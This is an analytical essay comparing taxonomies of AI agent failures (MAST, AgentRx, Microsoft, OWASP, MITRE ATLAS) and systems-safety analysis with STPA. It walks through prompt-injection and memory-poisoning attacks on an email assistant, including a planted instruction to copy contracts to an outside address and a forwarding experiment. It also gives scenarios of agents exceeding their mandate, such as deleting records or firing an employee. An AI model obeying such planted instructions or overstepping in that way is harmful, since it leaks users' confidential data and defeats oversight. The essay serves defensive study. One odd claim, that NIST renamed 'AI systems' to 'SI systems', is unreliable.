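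Programmers assign each bug exactly one of eight types. A function defect affects a significant capability and should require a formal design change. Fixing an assignment defect changes only a few lines of code, for example to give a variable the right starting value. A checking defect is a failure to validate data before using it. Build defects come from mistakes in version control or in merging code. The other types are interface, timing, algorithm and documentation defects. Programmers took at most four minutes to record a bug's type.

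A separate table links each type to a stage of development. A function defect points to high-level design even if nobody notices it until the final system test, and a timing defect points to low-level design. Each type also has an expected trend during development. Function defects should become rare by the system test, so a product that still has many then has probably reached the test too early.

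Chillarege and colleagues tried this on a component with a troubled history. The number of defects almost doubled in its last six months, and function defects rose to almost half of the total. A manager who saw only the rising total might have ordered more testing, but the high share of function defects suggested going back to review the design. They chose the component because they already knew its development had gone badly, so the pilot shows only that the classification could have raised an alarm.

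Researchers classified customer reports of a class of memory-corruption bugs in MVS, an IBM operating system, by trigger, the condition that brings a hidden bug to the surface. Boundary conditions were the most common trigger. This finding is persuasive because engineers had assumed that timing was the main trigger, and it accounted for only 12.4%. Inspecting the code for boundary cases would therefore find more of these bugs than testing on many hardware configurations, at the same cost or less.

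The first pilot used five defect types, and working with a production laboratory led the researchers to expand them to eight. Roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University later adapted the scheme in *Robot Orthogonal Defect Classification* because developers of mobile robots fixed defects, forgot them and then encountered them again.

Agent taxonomies share the aim of the IBM scheme but lack its main safeguard. Chillarege and colleagues designed that scheme to avoid relying on a reader's judgement of what went wrong. People label agent traces before anyone has repaired the agent, so the labels record that kind of judgement.

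### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, covers systems in which several agents divide up a task. Six annotators with experience of such systems read just over 150 traces from five of them, at least 30 from each:

- ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate the staff of a software company
- HyperAgent, in which a planner directs agents that find, edit and run code
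- AppWorld, in which a supervisor directs agents for services such as Gmail and Spotify
- AG2, a general framework for agents that converse, which they tested on mathematics problems

The annotators marked each place where something went wrong and gave it a short label, or code. They compared each new code with the existing ones and continued until further traces produced nothing new, which grounded theorists call saturation. They then grouped related codes into a first set of failure modes. Three annotators independently applied these modes to the same five traces, often disagreed, and split, merged, deleted or redefined modes until they resolved their differences. Two more rounds on fresh traces brought agreement to a reported kappa of 0.88. They also applied the finished taxonomy, unchanged, to two systems they had held back, Magentic-One and OpenManus.

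This work was laborious, but the six annotators must have skimmed a good deal. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent a little over 20 hours on the main analysis. Even if they divided the traces evenly, that comes to about 50 minutes per trace.

Given the definitions and some examples, OpenAI's o1 model labelled the remaining traces. The frequencies below come from the first set of just over 200 traces, which the team later extended to 1,642.

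| Failure mode | What happens | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification issues** | | **41.8%** |
| Disobey task specification | An agent ignores a requirement of the task | 11.0% |
| Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role | 0.5% |
| Step repetition | An agent repeats steps | 17.1% |
| Loss of conversation history | An agent loses track of earlier context | 3.3% |
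| Unaware of termination conditions | An agent fails to recognise that the task is complete | 9.8% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **36.9%** |
| Conversation reset | The dialogue unexpectedly starts again | 2.3% |
| Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on a wrong assumption | 11.7% |
| Task derailment | An agent drifts away from the task | 7.2% |
| Information withholding | An agent keeps back something another agent needs | 1.7% |
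| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 0.2% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 14.0% |
| **Task verification** | | **21.3%** |
| Premature termination | The run stops too early | 7.8% |
| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 6.8% |
| Incorrect verification | A check takes place but reaches the wrong verdict | 6.7% |

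The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failure labels, not of the traces. Step repetition made up 17.1% of the labels, but it must have appeared in a larger share of the traces if they had several labels each, as later traces did.

Cemri and colleagues illustrate the label "information withholding" with a trace from AppWorld. A supervisor agent tells a phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent opens the documentation, which explains that the username is the account's phone number, but tries the email address anyway. When the login fails, it reports that the credentials are wrong and asks for the correct ones, without mentioning that the username should be a phone number. The supervisor doesn't ask what format the username should take. After repeated failed logins, the task fails. Cemri and colleagues also note the supervisor's failure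 to seek clarification, which has its own entry in the list.

The often-quoted failure rates from this work range from 41.0% for AG2 on olympiad problems to 86.7% for AppWorld. ChatDev failed on 66.7% of its tasks, which included simple programs such as Tic-Tac-Toe and Sudoku. The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the rates describe the 2024 generation of models. The rates can't be used to rank the systems, because most of the benchmarks differed.

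MAST's failure categories have remained applicable for longer than its measured failure rates. Sebin and colleagues applied MAST to 310 traces from three models released in 2025 that were working on IT incidents. They found many of the same failure modes, but in different proportions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, lost its conversation history in 24% of traces, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash never did.

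For safety, the definition of failure is a more serious limit than the age of the models. Cemri and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it missed the goal of its task. They deliberately left out inefficiency, such as an agent fetching ten songs in ten separate exchanges when one would have done, and left security for future work. If the email assistant sends the supplier the right invoice but also leaks a contract, its run could count as a success.

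### Symptoms and causes

Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that different root causes can produce similar behaviour. An agent may act without a piece of information because another agent withheld it, because the agent ignored it, or because it was lost from a long or badly managed context. Three of MAST's modes cover some of these causes. Cemri and colleagues argue that such fine distinctions help to separate the causes, but they also warn that an automated labeller may confuse modes with similar symptoms.

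Their first mode has the same difficulty. An agent that disobeys its task specification may be part of a badly designed system, may have received a vague request, may have misunderstood a clear one, or may have understood it and still not complied. In one test they asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily word, and it wrote a program with a small fixed list of words. When they asked again and explicitly ruled out a fixed list, it used another one. They concluded that the fault lay in ChatDev's design. The second request makes vagueness an unlikely cause, but a weakness in the underlying model would have produced the same result.

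MAST's category names contain a diagnosis. The label "specification issues" points a developer to the system's design, much as the label "function defect" points an IBM manager to the design review. But IBM's programmers had a completed fix to support that inference. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a later study of coding agents, classes MAST among the work that describes failures without a structure to explain them.

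### Several labels per run, or one

In MAST, each trace gets a yes or no for each of the 14 modes, as Cemri and colleagues explain on the project's website. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead collected 170 failed runs from 11 kinds of task and gave each run a single cause.

The annotators first marked every failure in a run, including those from which the agent later recovered. They then looked for the critical failure, the earliest one in the causal chain from which the agent did not recover, and categorized the run by that failure alone. A checklist of yes-or-no questions helped with close calls, such as whether the agent had strayed from a correct plan or formed a wrong one.

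The table shows the results for the three systems from which the categories were derived. τ-bench simulates a shop's customer service, Flash diagnoses incidents in cloud services, and Magentic-One carries out tasks on the web and in files.

| Cause of the critical failure | τ-bench (39 runs) | Flash (42 runs) | Magentic-One (44 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departed from instructions or plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% |
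| Invented or dropped information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Made an invalid tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misread a tool's output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% |
| Misunderstood the user's goal | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Lacked information from the user | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% |
| Had no tool for the request | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% |
| Ran into a safety or access block | 0% | 0% | 20.5% |
| Met a system fault | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% |

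Because each run has one label, these percentages are shares of failed runs. A developer can see that a third of the shop agent's failures were due to missing information from the user, and can estimate how many runs might succeed if that problem were fully fixed. MAST's percentages do not support that estimate, since a run with four labels may still fail after a developer fixes one problem.

Giving each run a single label leaves out its other failures. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in the 44 Magentic-One runs, so the table omits 251 of them. It omits only 13 for each of the other two systems, which had 52 failures in 39 runs and 55 in 42. The choice between one label and several therefore matters most for long runs in which agents go wrong repeatedly.

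Allowing several labels per run also lets researchers count the failure modes in each run. Sebin and colleagues found an average of 2.6 modes per failed run for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, and they argue that an agent with fewer simultaneous problems is easier to repair. They could also look for the same modes in successful runs, which would be impossible if they labeled only the cause of failure. Step repetition, the most frequent mode in MAST's first set, appeared in more than 90% of the successful runs by Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model. An agent investigating an outage, like an engineer, often needs to check the same reading twice. A team that worked on the most common label simply because it was common could therefore waste effort or even do harm.

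This comparison comes close to Coplien's test for anti-patterns, that they should be present in failures and absent from successes. The results are still rough. Sebin and colleagues name incorrect verification as the strongest predictor of failure, but list it among the problems agents can recover from. Some of the modes they call fatal, such as stopping too early, are almost failures by definition.

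A single label requires a stronger judgement about cause. In one Magentic-One run, annotators for the earlier Who&When dataset blamed a failed web-browsing step. Barke and colleagues point out that the system recovered by handing the job to a different agent, and that the run was lost only later, when an agent invented a file path. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) places the cause at the first point where the run departs from what an ideal agent would have done, which could well be the browsing step. Two schemes with one label per run can therefore label the same run differently even when everyone agrees on what happened.

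Barke and colleagues call the critical failure "unrecoverable", but a trace shows only that the agent did not recover that time. A second attempt from the same step might succeed. AI judges also often disagree about where a run went wrong. In *ReCast* (2026), three models each picked the step at which a failed run had gone wrong. Their valid answers were unanimous in 766 of 1,496 runs, and 384 runs needed human review.

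### What saturation depends on

Cemri and colleagues (MAST) and Barke and colleagues (AgentRx) both stopped adding categories when new traces showed no new kinds of failure, but their lists differ. MAST has no equivalent for four of AgentRx's nine categories: invalid tool calls, requests for which there is no tool, safety or access blocks, and system faults. Barke and colleagues ran their automated labeller on 1,022 of MAST's traces, and it gave 7.6% of them a label that MAST lacks. The labeller was right in only 46% to 66% of runs in their main tests. But if even some of those labels are correct, failures missing from MAST were already in the kind of material that Cemri and colleagues had collected.

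Anyone who reads traces also has to decide how to sort the failures in them. *TRACE*, an analysis of about 10,000 runs, groups failures by the ability the agent lacked, such as monitoring its own progress. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups them by where they appear in the trace, whether in the agent's reasoning, in the control of its steps or in its actions. The first grouping may suit someone who trains models, and the second someone who debugs the surrounding program.

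The counts also don't show how common a failure is in general. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on 397 failures from the research literature and 1,196 from GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report bugs, and attributes the differences between the two sets to what each source makes visible. Benchmarks are just as selective. Missing information from the user was the most common cause of failure in τ-bench, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, but it caused none of the failures in the Magentic-One runs.

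## The case for risk lists written by security experts

Traces only contain failures that have already happened. For a common failure, such as an agent repeating steps, this hardly matters, because a few hundred runs will include plenty of examples. But suppose an email assistant leaks a confidential contract once in 10,000 runs. Someone who read 1,642 traces, the size of MAST's full set, would have an 85% chance of seeing no leak. A large company whose assistants make 10,000 runs a week should expect about one leak a week.

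Attacks are even harder to sample. How often they happen depends on what attackers know and want, so a method can become common soon after someone publishes it, even if it never appears in older traces. Security teams therefore write down attacks they expect to work before criminals use them. Early lists also reach developers while they can still change the design. Microsoft's AI Red Team warns in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* that some defences, such as having agents prove their identity to one another, are part of a system's architecture and hard to add later.

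Defenders also need common names for attacks, so that two companies can tell whether they face the same one. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". This is the consultancy's impression of its work, not a measurement. Plausible scenarios are easy to invent, so a list written before there is evidence of real attacks can fill up with ones that never come, and each takes time to test for.

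### Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. In April 2025 it published a paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* defines 27 failure modes. Before defining them, Bryan, Severi and colleagues interviewed outside practitioners who were building agents, then worked with groups across Microsoft, including its security response centre and several teams developing agents. Based on these consultations, they limited the taxonomy to systems that can do some or all of five things: act autonomously, observe an environment, change it, remember, and collaborate with other agents.

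They then looked for failures by attacking existing systems and reviewing code and threat models. A threat model is a structured account of what an attacker might want from a system and how they could get it. They also spoke to researchers designing future agents, so that the list would cover systems nobody had built yet.

When Microsoft announced the taxonomy, it described these steps in a different order. The team first catalogued failures from its own red teaming, then used the outside interviews to refine the result. That order would give the list a firmer basis, because it would start from observed failures rather than interviews. But Microsoft has since called the first version of the taxonomy "largely forward-looking", which suggests that observed failures played a limited part.

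Bryan and colleagues describe their method as a failure mode and effects analysis, but they publish only part of one. They give the likely effects, the kinds of system at risk and a sample scenario for new failures, and explain why agents make older failures worse. They don't score failures for severity, probability or detectability. This avoids the dubious arithmetic of the risk priority number, but developers get little help ranking the 27 failures, apart from a remark that prompt injection is potentially the most significant.

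The list separates security failures, which cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. It also separates novel failures, which are unique to agents, from existing ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | Harmful content in messages between agents; unfair allocation among users; organisational knowledge loss; putting the goal before users' safety | Takeover of an existing agent; insertion of malicious agents; impersonation of a trusted agent; subversion of the agents' workflow; tampering with the way new agents are set up; jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) assembled across several agents |
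| **Existing** | Decisions nobody can trace or account for; unhealthy attachment to an agent; amplified bias; agents posing as people; consent without enough information; invented facts; misread instructions | Memory poisoning and theft; targeted knowledge base poisoning; cross-domain prompt injection; bypass of human approval; compromised tools; incorrect permissions; resource exhaustion; insufficient isolation; excessive agency; loss of data provenance |

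The borders between categories are not always clear. In one sample scenario, an agent must add entries to a full database, so it deletes all the old ones. In another, a manager asks an agent for advice about a struggling employee, and the agent fires the employee. Neither scenario involves an attacker, and in both the agent goes far beyond what anyone wanted. Yet Bryan and colleagues class the first as a novel safety failure and the second as an existing security failure, under excessive agency.

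Whether a risk is "novel" also depends on what it is compared with. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) uses the word for risks that come from putting a machine learning model inside an agent, as opposed to flaws found in any software. Attacks through hostile data therefore count as novel under the government's definition, while Microsoft classes prompt injection as existing because chatbots were already vulnerable to it.

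### The OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS

OWASP is a volunteer organisation best known for its list of the ten most critical security risks in web applications. In December 2025 it published a similar list for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced it on behalf of the project's leaders in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The list's ten entries are Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse, Identity and Privilege Abuse, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, Unexpected Code Execution, Memory and Context Poisoning, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Cascading Failures, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, and Rogue Agents.

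Volunteers led the drafting, hundreds of contributors commented, and a board of experts from companies, research institutes and government reviewed the result. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks", but in their announcement they name a real case for only six of the ten risks. Cascading Failures and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication are among the four without one. They also do not separate researchers' demonstrations from criminal attacks.

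MITRE ATLAS catalogues what attackers do to AI systems and grades each technique by the evidence that it works. It is arranged by "tactic" (the attacker's goal at a given stage) and "technique" (the means of achieving it). Since September 2025, each technique has carried one of three grades, defined in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones have worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" ones have been used in a real attack.

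MITRE runs the catalogue but relies heavily on outsiders for material. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques, adapting them from its own matrix. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 contributing companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. They report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and a move to monthly releases.

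| | Microsoft | OWASP agentic list | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company's red team, after consulting colleagues and outside practitioners | Volunteer leaders, with public contributors and a review board | MITRE, drawing on submissions from companies and the public |
| Evidence for an entry | Expert judgement and a plausible scenario | Expert agreement, with real cases for some entries | At least a research demonstration |
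| Unit | Failure mode | Risk | Attack technique |
| Includes failures with no attacker | Yes | In part | No |

The three lists differ in what they count as an entry, so a failure can appear in one but not another. Microsoft's taxonomy has an entry for an agent that deletes a whole table because it misunderstood "get rid of it", but ATLAS does not, because no adversary was involved. OWASP's "risk" is the loosest unit, since Tool Misuse is an action, Cascading Failures describes a way that damage spreads, and Rogue Agents are a kind of agent. None of the three lists is organised by underlying flaw, as the Common Weakness Enumeration is for ordinary software.

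### One attack in three vocabularies

Suppose an attacker gets a price list into the folder that the email assistant searches. The file contains a hidden instruction to remember to copy every future contract to an outside address. The assistant reads the file while answering a routine question and saves the instruction to its long-term memory. Two weeks later, the worker asks it to send a contract to a colleague, and the assistant also sends a copy to the attacker. An analyst could label each step as follows.

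| Step | Microsoft | OWASP | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker plants the file | Targeted knowledge base poisoning | Memory and Context Poisoning | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning |
| The assistant obeys the hidden line | Cross-domain prompt injection | Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection |
| It saves the instruction | Memory poisoning | Memory and Context Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory |
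| It sends the contract out | Agent action abuse, which is an effect and not a failure mode | Tool Misuse | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

The lists differ most over what counts as memory. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises the OWASP entry as the poisoning of memory, context windows (the text a model is given) or the document stores an agent searches. Microsoft has separate entries for memory and for document stores. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* separates memory, which lasts from one conversation to the next, from the thread, the current conversation. MITRE covers the planted document separately, in *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*. If the assistant had obeyed the price list once and stored nothing, an analyst using OWASP's list could still record memory and context poisoning, while one using Microsoft's would not record memory poisoning.

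Each step also has a different remedy. Stricter folder permissions would stop the planting, and requiring outside approval for every new memory, as Bryan and colleagues suggest, would stop the saving. A team that records only "Memory and Context Poisoning" doesn't distinguish between the two steps.

Bryan and colleagues tested the later steps on an email assistant that ran on GPT-4o and could read and write its own memory. They first sent it an email containing an instruction to forward future correspondence about internal code to an outside address, then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten of which concerned code and needed a reply. The assistant forwarded sensitive messages in four of those ten cases. The attack failed in the other six only because the assistant hadn't searched its memory. When they told it to do so before every reply, which would normally be a sensible improvement, the attack's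 success rate rose above 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated mail correctly, so its user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes how Cisco researchers exploited a similar weakness in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A user copied a software project and approved the agent's suggestion to install the packages it needed. A malicious package then wrote to the agent's memory, and this change influenced the agent's behaviour in other projects and after restarts. Anthropic closed that route by removing user memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions a model trusts most. The article was written by a leader of the group behind OWASP's Memory and Context Poisoning entry, who assigns the case to that entry because the effect persisted. Someone classifying the case by how the attack got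 in could equally choose Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities.

Having these names early proved useful. According to Automation Switch's *How AI Agent Memory Gets Poisoned*, Microsoft reported in February 2026 that 31 companies had made 50 attempts to influence the memory of AI assistants so that the assistants would promote them. ATLAS had added an entry for memory poisoning the previous autumn, so Microsoft could tag the attempts with an identifier that other defenders already knew. The name still fitted, although the attackers in the white paper's scenarios were stealing documents rather than seeking promotion.

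### How the lists spread and multiply

These lists have many contributors in common. OWASP's review board included Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, and Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of Zenity. It also included Apostol Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson, who contributed to the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards agency (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The lists also cite one another, since Bryan and colleagues drew on an earlier OWASP document about threats to agents. Agreement between the lists is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because it may only reflect the views of the same few dozen people.

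Published entries quickly become a basis for selling products and certifying organisations. Palo Alto Networks explains how its product addresses each of OWASP's ten entries, which gives buyers a ready-made way to compare suppliers. According to *Stop AI agents from being weaponized through their own memory (OWASP)*, a developer named Gudur designed a tool for protecting agents' memory around the Memory and Context Poisoning entry and hand-picked 40 test attacks. OWASP launched an "adoption challenge" alongside its list, with certification for organisations that put the list into practice.

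Governance documents also use these lists. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) turns each entry into controls and governance checkpoints. It also compares the list with guidance on agents that six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued in May 2026.

FINOS's governance framework for the finance industry refers to six of the ten entries in the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The *AI Exchange*, another OWASP project, claims to have shaped an international AI security standard, ISO/IEC 27090, and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act.

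Standards bodies also write risk lists. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its next taxonomy, which focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST hopes to establish "a common language" that other standards can use. The 2025 edition had the same aim but used the term "AI systems", which the new draft changes to "SI systems", where SI stands for super intelligence.

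Risk lists multiply partly because they serve different purposes. A red team planning an attack needs a list of techniques, while a manager deciding what to fund needs a list of risks. New technology also creates threats that do not fit existing frameworks, which is why Microsoft wanted a vocabulary for them. Companies can also benefit from publishing lists, because a company whose categories become standard can present itself as an authority on the problem its products are sold to solve.

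OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models already had an entry on excessive agency, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues felt that agents needed deeper treatment and wrote a separate list for them. In September 2026, OWASP revised the first list and moved excessive agency from sixth place to third (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems...*).

### Tables that map one list to another

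When there are too many lists, people usually make a table that matches their entries. With such a table, a bank that records incidents by OWASP entry can look up the related ATLAS techniques and read their case studies.

A plain table doesn't record whether two matched entries are the same thing, one is part of the other, or one leads to the other. In a drafting discussion, OWASP contributors asked for one sentence on each mapping to its other lists, which leaves little room to explain. More information is lost when someone combines two tables. Suppose an attacker poisons a single conversation, which ATLAS classes under Thread. One table matches Thread to OWASP's Memory and Context Poisoning, and another matches that entry to Microsoft's memory poisoning. Both matches are reasonable, but a reader who follows one and then the other would classify an attack that ended with the conversation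 as a lasting change to the agent's memory. The reader would also lose ATLAS's evidence grade, because the other two lists have no place for it.

Different people will also produce different tables. *Your ATs to Ts* (2025), which matches attack techniques to tasks for securing the software supply chain, treats mapping as subjective and compares the results of four independent strategies to see where they agree. Few publishers of agent risk lists appear to make a similar comparison.

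Tables also go out of date. MITRE releases a new major version of ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, twice a year, and CTID, the MITRE centre that maintains many of these tables, has to revise them to match. In April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion category into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Anyone whose table pointed to the old category had to decide which new category each row belonged in. ATLAS changes more often, every month.

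### Checklists and threat modelling

In its June 2026 revision, Microsoft says that for people building agents, its taxonomy is "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". Microsoft tells them to ask of each failure mode whether it can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. This is Microsoft's answer to critics who fear that companies will tick off the entries in such lists and stop thinking.

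The memory experiment shows why the second question matters. A checklist might include making sure that the assistant consults its memory reliably, and a developer who did so would have doubled the attack's success rate. A developer who asked under what conditions a poisoned memory could do harm would have been more likely to notice that frequent lookups were one of them. Bryan and colleagues also warn that their list is not exhaustive and that not every entry applies to every agent, so it does not work as a simple checklist.

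Yet the same Microsoft post tells companies to treat four of its new categories as "mandatory test classes" for any agent that touches live business data or the outside world. This is defensible because a required test can still involve thought, but checklists begin with requirements like this. Microsoft also can't control how buyers and auditors use its categories or OWASP's. An auditor who has to certify many agents will want yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a control for memory poisoning. A company could answer yes whether a person approves every new memory or a filter scans for a few known phrases.

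## The systems-safety objection: accidents in which no part fails

An email assistant could satisfy every item on an auditor's checklist and still leak a contract because of how its parts work together. Systems-safety engineers object to lists of failures for this reason. Leveson and Thomas (2018) support the objection in the *STPA Handbook* with accidents in which every component did what its designers had specified.

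One such accident was the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, so that its software could shut off the descent engines at once. Unfolding the legs made the sensors give false signals. Engineers expected this, but nobody put it in the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The programmers had started the software early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

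A less serious case happened on Washington state's car ferries. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson and Thomas blame the habit of studying each part of a system alone and adding up the results. This works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and have no feedback loops between them. Older electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions, but agents do not, because the result of each tool call goes back into the model's context and can change which tool it calls next. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that the risks of agents therefore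 come less from single tool calls than from their combination. Testing a search tool and a mail tool separately reveals little about an agent that has both.

Studying only the parts can also lead to the wrong repair. At the University of Graz, the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. They broke because the simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, and without that cue pilots braked harder and for longer. Someone looking only at the pedals would order stronger ones or retrain the pilots.

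Whether anything failed on the lander depends on what counts as a failure. Avižienis and colleagues would call the missing requirement a fault, so their vocabulary can describe the accident. The objection is about where people look. An engineer who asks how each part of the lander could break has little reason to ask what happens when a working sensor sends its usual noise to working software.

Leveson's own account of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. Accidents happen when the controllers do not keep the whole system within safe limits, often because a process model no longer matches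 reality. The lander's software, for example, had a process model that wrongly placed the spacecraft on the ground. STAMP treats broken parts as one cause among several. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends the argument to AI systems, where a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly.

### The email assistant under STPA

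System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a procedure based on STAMP for finding such accidents in advance. It has four steps.

The analyst first lists the losses that the people affected would not accept, and then the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the email assistant, one loss is that confidential information gets out, and another is that the company loses business through mishandled correspondence. Two hazards could lead to them:

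- H1: Outgoing mail delivers confidential material to someone with no right to see it.
- H2: A message that needs an answer by a certain time does not get one.

Neither hazard mentions the model or any tool. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because an analyst who names a part this early tends to overlook less obvious causes. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. The constraint for H1 is that confidential material in outgoing mail must reach only people with a right to see it.

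The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run down from those with authority and feedback runs up. Suppose the company requires the worker's approval for mail to outside addresses but, to avoid needless prompts, not for mail to colleagues. The structure might then look like this.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT administrator | Approval check | Sets which messages need approval | Monthly log of sent mail |
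| Worker | Assistant | Makes requests, opens folders, approves drafts | Drafts awaiting approval, daily summary |
| Assistant | Search tool and mail server | Searches for files, sends messages | Incoming mail, files, delivery notices |
| Approval check | Mail server | Releases a message or holds it for the worker | The address on the message |
| Owner of a mailing list | The list | Adds and removes members | Requests to join |

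Strangers who write to the mailbox have no authority over the assistant, so they are not in the first column and their messages are only information. In these terms, prompt injection happens when the assistant acts on information as if it were a command.

In the third step, the analyst asks when each command would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four types of unsafe control action. A controller may omit a needed command, or may give one that causes a hazard. It may give a safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order. Finally, a command that continues over time may last too long or stop too soon. The email assistant provides an example of each.

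| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant does not send a reply when a supplier's deadline is that day. | H2 |
| Given | The approval check releases a confidential message when one of the people who will receive it has no right to see it. | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The assistant sends a file before reading a later message in which the supplier warns that its account has been hacked. | H1 |
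| Wrong duration | The worker leaves the contracts folder open to the assistant after the task that needed it is over. | H1 |

Each entry states the actual circumstances that make the command unsafe, not what the controller believes they are, because the next step covers mistaken process models. The analyst also keeps an entry even if a safeguard exists. The worker might spot a leak in the daily summary, but STPA assumes the worst case, that the worker misses it.

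The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe control action might happen. In one scenario involving the approval check, a worker asks the assistant to send a draft supply contract to the project team. The search tool returns the right draft, and the model addresses it to the project's mailing list, as a colleague would. The list has an internal address, so the approval check releases the message. The mail server then delivers it to every member, including an engineer from an outside firm that is bidding for the contract. The list's owner added the engineer last month to receive meeting notes.

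This scenario has no attacker, and the model, the tools and the worker all behave as designed. The approval check lacks the feedback it needs, because it receives an address but has to determine who will read the message. One remedy is to have the mail server supply the mailing list's members first, so that the check can hold the message if any of them are outsiders.

A team doing an FMEA would ask how each step in the assistant's flowchart could fail. It might well list "confidential file attached", but it would look for the cause in a faulty step, such as a search that returned the wrong file. A better search tool would not have prevented this leak. The leak would fall outside ATLAS because there was no adversary, and probably outside MAST because the agent completed its task. An analyst could file it under "incorrect permissions" in Microsoft's taxonomy afterwards, but an entry that broad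 is unlikely to have led anyone to check the mailing list beforehand. A developer applying Meta's Rule of Two might not count email to an internal address as external communication.

The example makes STPA look better than it is, though, because the control structure includes the mailing list's owner from the start. An analyst who left out the owner's row could easily have missed the leak too.

### STPA applied to language-model agents

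Doshi and colleagues analysed an agent much like the email assistant. It resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the reason. There is no attacker here either. It is debatable whether the model made a mistake, since nobody had marked the appointment as private.

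They asked what each affected person would value, and turned those values into losses and then into two requirements. Notification emails must leave out private details unless the user authorises them, and everyone attending an event must hear promptly about any change to it. They rewrote these requirements as rules that a program could enforce on tool calls. No email may contain data that should be kept private from its recipient, and one email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

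To check the rules, they described the agent in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches all possible runs up to a set length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found leaks. With them it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is good evidence about the modelled agent but not about a real one, because they had not yet built the program that would intercept tool calls. The rules also depend on correct labels for private data and its permitted readers, so the agent would still leak data if someone wrongly labelled the project mailing list as internal. They describe neither a control structure nor a check for each of the four types of unsafe control action, so their result mainly supports the first step of STPA, which is to start from losses.

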